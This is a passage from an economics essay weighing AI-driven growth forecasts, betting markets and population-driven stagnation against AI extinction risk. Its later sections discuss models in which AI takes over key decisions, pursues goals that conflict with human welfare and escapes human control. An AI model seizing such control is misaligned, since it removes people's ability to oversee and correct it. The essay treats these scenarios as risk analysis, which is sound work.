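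In the model, the answers imply median GDP growth of 5.3 percent in 2030, with the middle half of respondents between about 3 and 10 percent. The survey didn't ask about GDP growth, so this doesn't mean that Americans expect such growth. An earlier survey asked the public for a forecast, and the median for 2025 to 2029 was 2.4 percent a year. The surveys were taken at different times, and one figure is for a single year while the other is a five-year average. Still, the gap suggests that people can have high expectations of AI without having thought through what these would mean for GDP. The 5.3 percent figure also calls for caution because only 3,259 respondents answered every question needed to calculate it.

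### What do economists expect by 2050?

The earlier survey, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* by Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), ran from October 2025 to February 2026. It collected forecasts from 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy organisations, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public.

Each forecaster made one set of forecasts based on their own view of AI's future and another for a "rapid" scenario, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030 and does them as cheaply and reliably. The table shows median forecasts of annual US GDP growth.

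| Group | 2025–2029 | 2045–2049 | 2025–2029, rapid AI | 2045–2049, rapid AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Economists | 2.5 percent | 2.5 percent | 3.3 percent | 3.5 percent |
| AI experts | 2.5 percent | 3.0 percent | 3.7 percent | 5.3 percent |
| Superforecasters | 2.5 percent | 2.5 percent | 3.7 percent | 4.0 percent |
| Public | 2.4 percent | 2.8 percent | 3.5 percent | 4.5 percent |

On average, economists gave the rapid scenario a 14 percent chance. Even in that scenario, they expected growth no faster than the United States has seen before. They pointed out that electricity, cars and computers took decades to raise productivity, and that power stations, chips and data centres take time to build.

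A forecast of 3.5 percent growth in a world where machines outdo people at most things would be sensible if AI automated only cognitive work. If cognitive work earns a third of income and ε is 0.5, unlimited output of it makes GDP 1.5 times as large. Spread over 20 years, that gain adds 2 percentage points a year to ordinary growth of about 1.5 percent, bringing it to 3.5 percent. But the rapid scenario also includes capable robots, and models in which machines do nearly everything give much faster growth. Growth would be as low as 3.5 percent only if firms were very slow to use the machines or a few human tasks remained essential.

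The economists' median forecast for the rapid scenario leaves out much of their uncertainty. Their pooled forecasts give a one in ten chance that growth would exceed 8.4 percent a year in 2045 to 2049. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagree mainly about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and less about whether it will arrive.

The survey closed before OpenAI's agents improved sharply during 2026, so respondents might now give rapid progress a higher probability. But if the economists raised that probability from 14 to 50 percent and kept their views about its effects, their average growth forecast for the late 2040s would rise by only about 0.4 percentage points. Better AI therefore won't settle the disagreement unless economists also see it change output.

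The sample is a weakness too. Only 147 of the 4,866 experts contacted completed the survey, which took about eight hours. The economists who responded were younger and more often European than the economists invited, though reweighting for experience and region made little difference to the results.

### Do AI companies have a stake in the answer?

Anthropic sells AI, and investors will pay more for the company if they expect AI to transform the economy. Its economists also measure how far AI has spread through occupations partly by how people use its own model, Claude. These are good reasons to be wary of the extreme scenario, especially since readers may remember the 15 percent figure and forget that it has no probability attached.

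On the other hand, the paper lists its inputs, and anyone can change them. Its authors also haven't argued for only one side. Jones derived the Empty Planet result and studies weak links, while Korinek has worked on models of explosive growth.

The survey allows a modest test for bias. Karger and colleagues report that employees of AI companies, like every other group, had a median growth forecast of about 2.5 percent for the years to 2030. AI experts were clearly more optimistic than economists about the effects of rapid progress, but nearly half of those experts worked in policy. They may also know more about AI, so their optimism alone isn't evidence of bias. Outside funders can have interests too. Coefficient Giving, which paid for the survey, has published research arguing that explosive growth deserves attention.

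### To 2035: one formula, a tenfold difference

Two much-cited estimates of AI's effect over ten years use the same formula and differ only in their inputs. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, first circulated in 2024, applies Hulten's theorem. If a task accounts for 1 percent of GDP and becomes 10 percent cheaper, total productivity rises by 1 percent of 10 percent, or 0.1 percent. The total gain is the sum of these increases over all tasks that AI affects. Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, repeated the calculation with inputs based on their own reading of the evidence.

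| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of GDP from tasks exposed to AI | 20 percent | 60 percent |
| Share of those tasks where AI is worth its cost | 23 percent | 50 percent |
| Saving in labour costs | 27 percent | 40 percent |
| Labour's share of the cost of these tasks | 53.5 percent | 57 percent |
| TFP gain over ten years (product) | 0.66 percent | 6.8 percent |
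| TFP gain per year | 0.07 points | 0.68 points |

The inputs come from the MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, which lets readers try their own values. Aghion and Bunel's values are 3, 2.2, 1.5 and 1.07 times Acemoglu's. The gap comes from these differences combined, as the ratios multiply to about 10.

The disagreement about cost is the easiest to judge. Both figures start from a study of computer vision, which found that AI was worth its cost in 23 percent of the tasks it could do. Acemoglu in effect holds the cost of AI constant for ten years. Aghion and Bunel let it fall by 22 percent a year, in line with the recent fall in computing costs, which raises the share to about 50 percent. If the cost halved every year, the share would reach 80 percent. Since computing keeps getting cheaper, Acemoglu's 23 percent looks too low for a ten-year forecast.

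The share of tasks exposed to AI is harder to settle. Studies that rate individual tasks put it near 20 percent, while one that rates the abilities each job requires puts it near 60 percent in the United States. Estimates of cost savings depend on which experiments are included. Acemoglu averaged trials with writers and customer service staff, and Aghion and Bunel added one with programmers. All these trials used AI that is now several generations old. Aghion and Bunel combined the lowest values they found in the literature, then the highest, and estimate that AI could add 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points to annual productivity growth.

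Aghion and Bunel also compared AI with earlier technologies. If AI matched the effect of computers in the United States after 1995, it would raise annual productivity growth by 0.8 percentage points. If it matched the effect of electricity in Europe in the 1920s, it would raise it by 1.3 points. Either boost would end once firms had finished adopting AI. Neither the formula nor the comparison includes AI's effect on the search for new ideas, the only effect they expect to raise growth permanently.

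Other forecasts for this period are higher. Moll and Imas doubt that double-digit growth is near, but their baseline of 4 to 5 percent a year would still double the growth rate. The economist Gad Levanon expects 3 to 4 percent a year through 2031 if there is no recession, according to EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026).

### A bet on 15 percent

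In August 2026, Moll and Andrew Ho bet against three people who think explosive growth may be near, on terms set out in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026). The philosopher William MacAskill staked $10,000 against Moll's $40,000. Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen each staked $25,000 against $100,000 from Ho.

MacAskill's side wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, American real GDP per person is at least 15 percent above the highest quarterly figure recorded at least a year earlier. This means a recovery from a recession isn't enough to win. If GDP per person fell from 100 to 85 and returned to 100 a year later, it would have grown by 18 percent without setting a new peak. The bet uses figures from the Bureau of Economic Analysis, adjusts the stakes for inflation, and counts only humans in the population, even if official statistics one day include AI systems.

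At odds of four to one, MacAskill's side breaks even on average if its chance of winning is 20 percent. The bet shows only that some people were willing to take the side that profits on average if the chance is higher, and others the side that profits if it is lower, so it isn't a consensus forecast. Optimists may want better odds than their beliefs require, because if they won, they would probably already be much richer. MacAskill avoids part of this problem because Moll would pay MacAskill's winnings to a charity working on AI safety or similar risks.

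In Anthropic's extreme scenario, MacAskill's side would win the bet at the start of 2030. The scenario's continuously compounded growth rate of 15.4 percent equals 16.6 percent over twelve months, or roughly 16 percent per person. But the bet is a poor test of milder accelerations, because MacAskill would lose even if income per person grew by 10 percent a year for seven years and nearly doubled.

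Two older bets run longer and concern the whole world. *Explosive Growth Bet*, by the economist Bryan Caplan, describes one between Matthew Barnett and Ted Sanders. Barnett wins if, by January 2043, world output or world energy use exceeds its previous yearly peak by more than 30 percent in a single year. *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* describes Caplan's own bet, which runs to the end of 2044. Caplan calls it "Feast-or-Famine" because Karnofsky expects AI to change the world economy dramatically but isn't sure whether for better or worse.

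### Beyond 2050

Official forecasters expect slower long-run growth than the economists in Karger and colleagues' study. The study compared the economists' forecast of 2.5 percent growth for 2045 to 2049 with projections by the US Congressional Budget Office and the OECD, one of which is 1.3 percent and the other 1.6 percent.

The slowdown in the Congressional Budget Office's forecast must come mainly from slower population growth, even though these figures look like the beginning of secular stagnation. The office expects TFP growth to rise from an average of 0.82 percent in 2025–2029 to 1.1 percent in the late 2040s, and the share of adults in the labour force to stay close to 62 percent. The economists in the survey were more optimistic still, forecasting TFP growth of 1.5 percent in the late 2040s, so neither forecast implies that ideas are running out.

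Few AI forecasts go past 2050, and those that do disagree widely. Karger and colleagues cite one from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, in which AI raises GDP by 1.5 percent by 2035 and 3.7 percent by 2075. That adds less than 0.04 percentage points to annual growth in the long run. They also cite Erdil and Besiroglu, who put the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at about 50 percent if AI that can broadly replace human workers arrives. Jones and Tonetti's two simulations alone span much of this range.

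Tom Davidson's 2021 report for Coefficient Giving, written before ChatGPT existed, is unusual in taking both extremes seriously over the same period. Davidson thought growth could become explosive by 2100 if AI replaced human workers, or slow down if it didn't and the number of researchers stopped growing. Most later forecasters have concentrated on AI and on much shorter horizons.

### Forecasts that end before the peak

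The next table compares the end date of each forecast with the two main projected dates for the population peak, 2056 in Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick's projection and about 2084 in the UN's.

| Forecast | Ends | Years before a 2056 peak | Years before a 2084 peak | Role of population |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Korinek and colleagues | 2030 | 26 | 54 | American labour force grows 0.33 percent a year |
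| Bet between MacAskill's and Moll's sides | 2033 | 23 | 51 | only to calculate GDP per person |
| Aghion and Bunel | 2034 | 22 | 50 | none |
| Karger and colleagues | 2049 | 7 | 35 | left to each respondent |

None of these forecasts models a shrinking world population and advancing AI together, though the survey comes closest. The Forecasting Research Institute's own summary of *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports that some economists expected demographic decline, wars and political instability to offset part of AI's boost to growth. Some of the respondents with the highest growth forecasts expected scientific breakthroughs to outweigh all of this. But the respondents mention only ageing and lower immigration, which reduce the number of workers in the United States, and not the separate effect of having fewer researchers worldwide to produce new ideas.

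In a rough calculation using the idea production function, with β at 3 and growth starting at 1 percent, 50 years of constant population leave income 18 percent lower than if growth had stayed at 1 percent. AI would have to raise productivity by 21 percent to close that gap. Acemoglu's estimate covers almost none of that increase, Aghion and Bunel's about a third, and Anthropic's extreme scenario about two thirds by 2030. In each case, if AI then stopped improving, growth would still fall to about 0.4 percent after 50 years. Whether AI prevents stagnation therefore depends on its effects after these forecasts end.

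The mismatch in dates is a bigger problem for forecasts of stagnation than for forecasts about AI. In a survey of 2,778 AI researchers that Karger and colleagues cite, the median estimate was that AI would outperform people at all tasks by 2047, nine years before even the early population peak. Forecasters can safely ignore the population plateau when predicting growth in 2035, because it is too distant to matter. But if they predict growth in 2085 from the number of human researchers alone, they have to assume that AI will have added little to research by then.

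## How bad would stagnation be, and is faster AI a safe way to avoid it?

Stagnation would leave future people poorer than they could have been. If it lasted for centuries, it would also lengthen the period in which humanity is able to destroy itself. But stagnation develops so slowly that delaying AI by a few years would do little harm, so avoiding stagnation is a weak reason to accept a serious risk of an AI catastrophe. Delaying AI for a century would do much more harm.

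### Stuck at a dangerous level

In his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, William MacAskill argued that a stalled civilisation stays longer at a stage where it can destroy itself but can't yet protect itself. According to *My take on What We Owe the Future* (elifland, 2022), MacAskill gave stagnation a 35 percent chance this century, more than any other scenario. He thought one country could end stagnation by restarting technological progress. But a single global culture might discourage such a country, and a shrinking population would make one less likely to appear.

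MacAskill put the expected length of stagnation at over 1,000 years, using the example of a 90 percent chance that it lasts a couple of centuries and a 10 percent chance that it lasts ten thousand years. This average overstates the danger. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 0.1 percent a year. The total risk is then 18 percent over two centuries and nearly 100 percent over ten thousand years. Weighting these by MacAskill's odds gives a risk of 26 percent, whereas stagnation lasting the average 1,180 years would carry a risk of 69 percent.

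Multiplying 26 percent by the 35 percent chance of stagnation gives a 9 percent chance that civilisation stalls and then destroys itself. The forecaster elifland puts the chance of stagnation at 5 percent, which lowers the result to about 1 percent. He expects AI to transform the economy by 2100, and thinks that if it doesn't, some countries would try human cloning or genetic enhancement before accepting stagnation.

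### When does growth make the world safer?

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) model this argument in *Existential Risk and Growth*. They define the hazard rate as the yearly probability that humanity goes extinct or suffers an equally complete and permanent loss. If the hazard rate stays at h, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−ht), which falls towards zero as t grows. Humanity can survive indefinitely only if the hazard rate falls fast enough that its sum over all future years is finite.

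Faster growth can reduce that total in two ways. If the danger depends on which technologies exist, faster progress means fewer years at each dangerous level. Richer people are also more willing to give up consumption to protect their lives. The hazard rate may therefore rise and then fall, a pattern the two economists call an existential risk Kuznets curve.

In their worked example, the hazard rate is 0.1 percent today, peaks in about 25 years and then declines, which gives humanity a 65 percent chance of surviving indefinitely. A sudden leap that skipped ten years of development would raise that chance by 0.7 percentage points.

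Slow growth may not be enough for indefinite survival, even if it never stops. With the example's parameters, income must grow faster than the fifth power of time. If population plateaus and β is 3, income eventually grows only as the cube root of time, so catastrophe is eventually certain in the model, though it could be far away. At a constant risk of 0.1 percent a year, it would take about 430 years to accumulate as much risk as the growing world faces over its entire future.

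The result depends on several assumptions. One is that extra consumption loses value quickly. Economists measure how quickly with a parameter γ, which must be above 1 for survival in the model. Another is that governments choose safety policy well. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which safety measures improve on a fixed schedule, however rich people are. Faster technological progress can then outpace the safety measures and make catastrophe certain.

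The danger may also come from inventing technologies rather than from living with them. If each invention carries the same risk whenever it is made, speeding up doesn't change the total risk. If making several risky inventions at once is more dangerous than making them one after another, speeding up can raise the total risk. In either case, stopping invention altogether would be safest.

Finally, in the model, all technologies speed up together, but AI might help people design pathogens sooner than it helps them make vaccines. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) suggests that if transformative AI is near, steering research towards safer technologies for several years could be quite valuable.

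*Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, a forum discussion, objects that speeding up may be unwise if risk is low today but will reach a high peak later. In the model, the height of the peak doesn't matter, because humanity has to cross it sooner or later. Whether waiting would lower the peak does matter, and the main argument for delaying AI is that it would. In a newer version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the least total risk is typically above zero and may be high. This is a good argument against stopping all progress but a weak one for hurrying AI, since much of AI's danger comes from building systems that nobody has built before.

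### Is slow growth tolerable?

Supporters of degrowth would welcome a smaller population and a smaller economy, because they think a finite planet can't sustain endless growth. The environmental critique *Radical longtermism and the seduction of endless growth* dismisses as fanciful the view that we should judge today's choices by their effects over millions of years.

Life in a stagnating rich country need not be bad. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, provides a way to measure the loss. He estimates that Americans value a year of life at about six times their yearly consumption. With γ at 2, a person's yearly welfare is then

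7 − 1/c,

where c is consumption relative to today's. After a century on the plateau, with c at 1.6, welfare is 6.4. Steady growth would have raised c to 2.7 and welfare to 6.6, a difference of about 4 percent. By this measure, stagnation costs each person alive in a century about as much as losing 4 percent of their lifespan. It would hurt poor countries more, because extra consumption is worth more there, but they can grow for decades by adopting technology that already exists.

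The environmental benefit of stagnation is less certain than it looks, because greenhouse gases accumulate even if a smaller economy pollutes less each year. If cleaner technology also stopped improving, a stagnant economy that still burned coal and oil would keep warming the planet. Slow growth helps the climate most if research on clean energy continues.

### How much risk is faster growth worth?

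In Jones's simplest model, AI raises consumption by 10 percent a year but carries a 1 percent yearly risk of extinction. The ratio of benefit to risk is 10, so society should keep using AI until a year of life is worth ten years' consumption. With γ at 1, that takes 40 years, by which time consumption has risen 55-fold and the total risk of extinction has reached one in three. With γ at 2, society stops after 4.5 years, when consumption is 57 percent higher and the total risk is 4 percent. If the yearly risk is 2 percent, the ratio falls to 5. A year of life is already worth more than five years' consumption, so society should never start.

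In Jones's second model, society risks extinction once, when it adopts AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year. The table shows the highest extinction risk worth taking.

| What AI brings if it succeeds | γ just above 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Growth of 10 percent a year | 35 percent | 4.9 percent | 1.9 percent |
| Immediate infinite consumption | 93 percent | 7.1 percent | 2.6 percent |
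| Growth of 10 percent, and death rates halve | 57 percent | 29 percent | 27 percent |

With γ at 2, even infinite consumption would raise yearly welfare only from 6 to 7, so it can't justify a large risk of extinction. Longer lives can justify such a risk because they add years of life, which extinction takes away. Jones's model also treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population. Anyone who thinks the chance of extinction is worse should accept less risk than the table allows.

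Stagnation makes the gamble on AI more attractive because it makes a future without AI worth less. If growth without AI starts at 2 percent and then fades as it does on a plateau with β at 3, the highest acceptable risk rises from 4.9 to 7.8 percent, with γ at 2. It would be 12 percent if growth without AI were zero from the start. So the threat of stagnation justifies at most a few extra percentage points of risk, unless AI also makes people live much longer.

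Weak links lower the acceptable risk, because they delay the economic gains but not harms such as the hacking of a virology lab, one of Jones's examples. If growth stayed at 2 percent for the first 20 years after society took the gamble and then rose to 10 percent, the acceptable risk would fall from 4.9 to about 2.3 percent.

### Does avoiding stagnation require an AI takeover?

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, divide the danger into four steps. AI that can do all economically valuable work arrives with probability p₁, takes over the main decisions with probability p₂, and has goals that conflict with human welfare with probability p₃. If its goals start out good, they may still go wrong later without correction, with probability p₄. The chance of extinction or permanent loss of control is

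p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄.

If each probability is 50 percent, the total is 19 percent.

The two economists then calculate how much risk a planner would accept for growth of 30 percent a year. The answer is 45 percent with γ at 1, and 0.28 percent with γ at 1.5 (misprinted as 0.0028 percent in one passage). The second figure is so low mainly because their calculation implies that people now consume about 47,000 times the amount at which life is just worth living. This makes a year of life worth more than 400 years' consumption, compared with six in Jones's model. With Jones's value, the acceptable risk would be about 16 percent.

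Their broader conclusion, that humanity spends too little on AI safety, doesn't depend on the extreme figure. In Jones's model with γ at 2, removing a 1 percent risk of extinction would be worth giving up about 11 percent of consumption forever.

In Growiec and Prettner's analysis, a growth explosion requires an AI takeover, because slow human decisions would otherwise hold the economy back. If people stay in charge, AI still raises growth and carries no risk of extinction from a takeover. This is encouraging because avoiding stagnation doesn't require an explosion, only a lasting gain in each researcher's output of about 3 percent a year if β is 3. However, they acknowledge that they leave out accidents and deliberate misuse, and they expect competition to push firms and governments to hand over control.

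### What would a delay cost?

People can respond to stagnation after it has begun, even two centuries later in Jones's model of population decline. But Growiec and Prettner expect an AI takeover to be irreversible, because AI would keep improving faster than people could.

This difference favours caution, but delay also postpones the faster growth that successful AI would bring. The next table shows when a ten-year delay is worthwhile in Jones's second model, with γ at 2 and successful AI again raising growth to 10 percent. The calculation assumes that the delay removes the whole risk.

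| World without AI, and what AI would bring | A ten-year delay pays if the risk is above |
| --- | --- |
| Growth of 2 percent, constant population | 1.6 percent |
| No growth, constant population | 2.2 percent |
| No growth, population falling 1 percent a year | 2.9 percent |
| Growth of 2 percent, and AI would halve death rates | 5.8 percent |

A falling population increases the loss from waiting because fewer people will be alive later to enjoy the benefits. Even so, the loss stays below 3 percent unless AI would also save many lives. Stagnation itself does little damage in a decade. If growth starts at 1 percent and population falls by 1 percent a year, income after ten years is less than 2 percent lower than it would be with steady growth.

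A delay can be worthwhile even if it removes only some of the risk. In the first row's scenario, cutting the risk from 5 to 4 percent would justify the delay. If AI would halve death rates, a ten-year delay would have to cut a 10 percent risk roughly in half to be worthwhile, because many people AI might have saved would die in the meantime.

Someone who cares only about humanity's survival would judge a delay in AI differently. At a hazard rate of 0.1 percent a year, ten more years add about 1 percentage point of risk from existing dangers, such as nuclear war. If AI would otherwise have ended those dangers, the delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk from AI by at least that much. According to Growiec and Prettner, the heads of leading AI companies have put the chance of doom at 10 to 25 percent, so a modest improvement in safety would justify a ten-year delay. A delay of a century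 would add more than 9 percentage points, about as much as the lower of those estimates.

The main uncertainty is how much a delay would improve safety. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models an AI company that can use its computing power to serve customers, improve its AI or research safety. He assumes a 75 percent risk of catastrophe at full speed, a figure taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If the company first puts all its computing power into safety and reaches each stage of development up to a year late, the risk falls to 8 percent. Customers then lose 13 percent of the value of AI services over five years.

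These figures assume that safety research is productive, but nobody has measured how much it reduces catastrophe risk. If the research were less than 57 percent as productive as in Gan's main scenario, no plan could keep monthly risk below his limit without delaying development by more than a year. Slowing down alone would not help much, because the company would still take the same risky steps towards stronger AI and would spend more months exposed to the systems it already had.

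Competition can also undo a delay. Gan limits the delay to a year because a rival might otherwise overtake the company. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models competing firms. In the model, giving each firm more resources always speeds up the arrival of advanced AI, but may raise or lower the risk of disaster. A delay is therefore most likely to help if it covers all the leading developers and they use the time for safety research.
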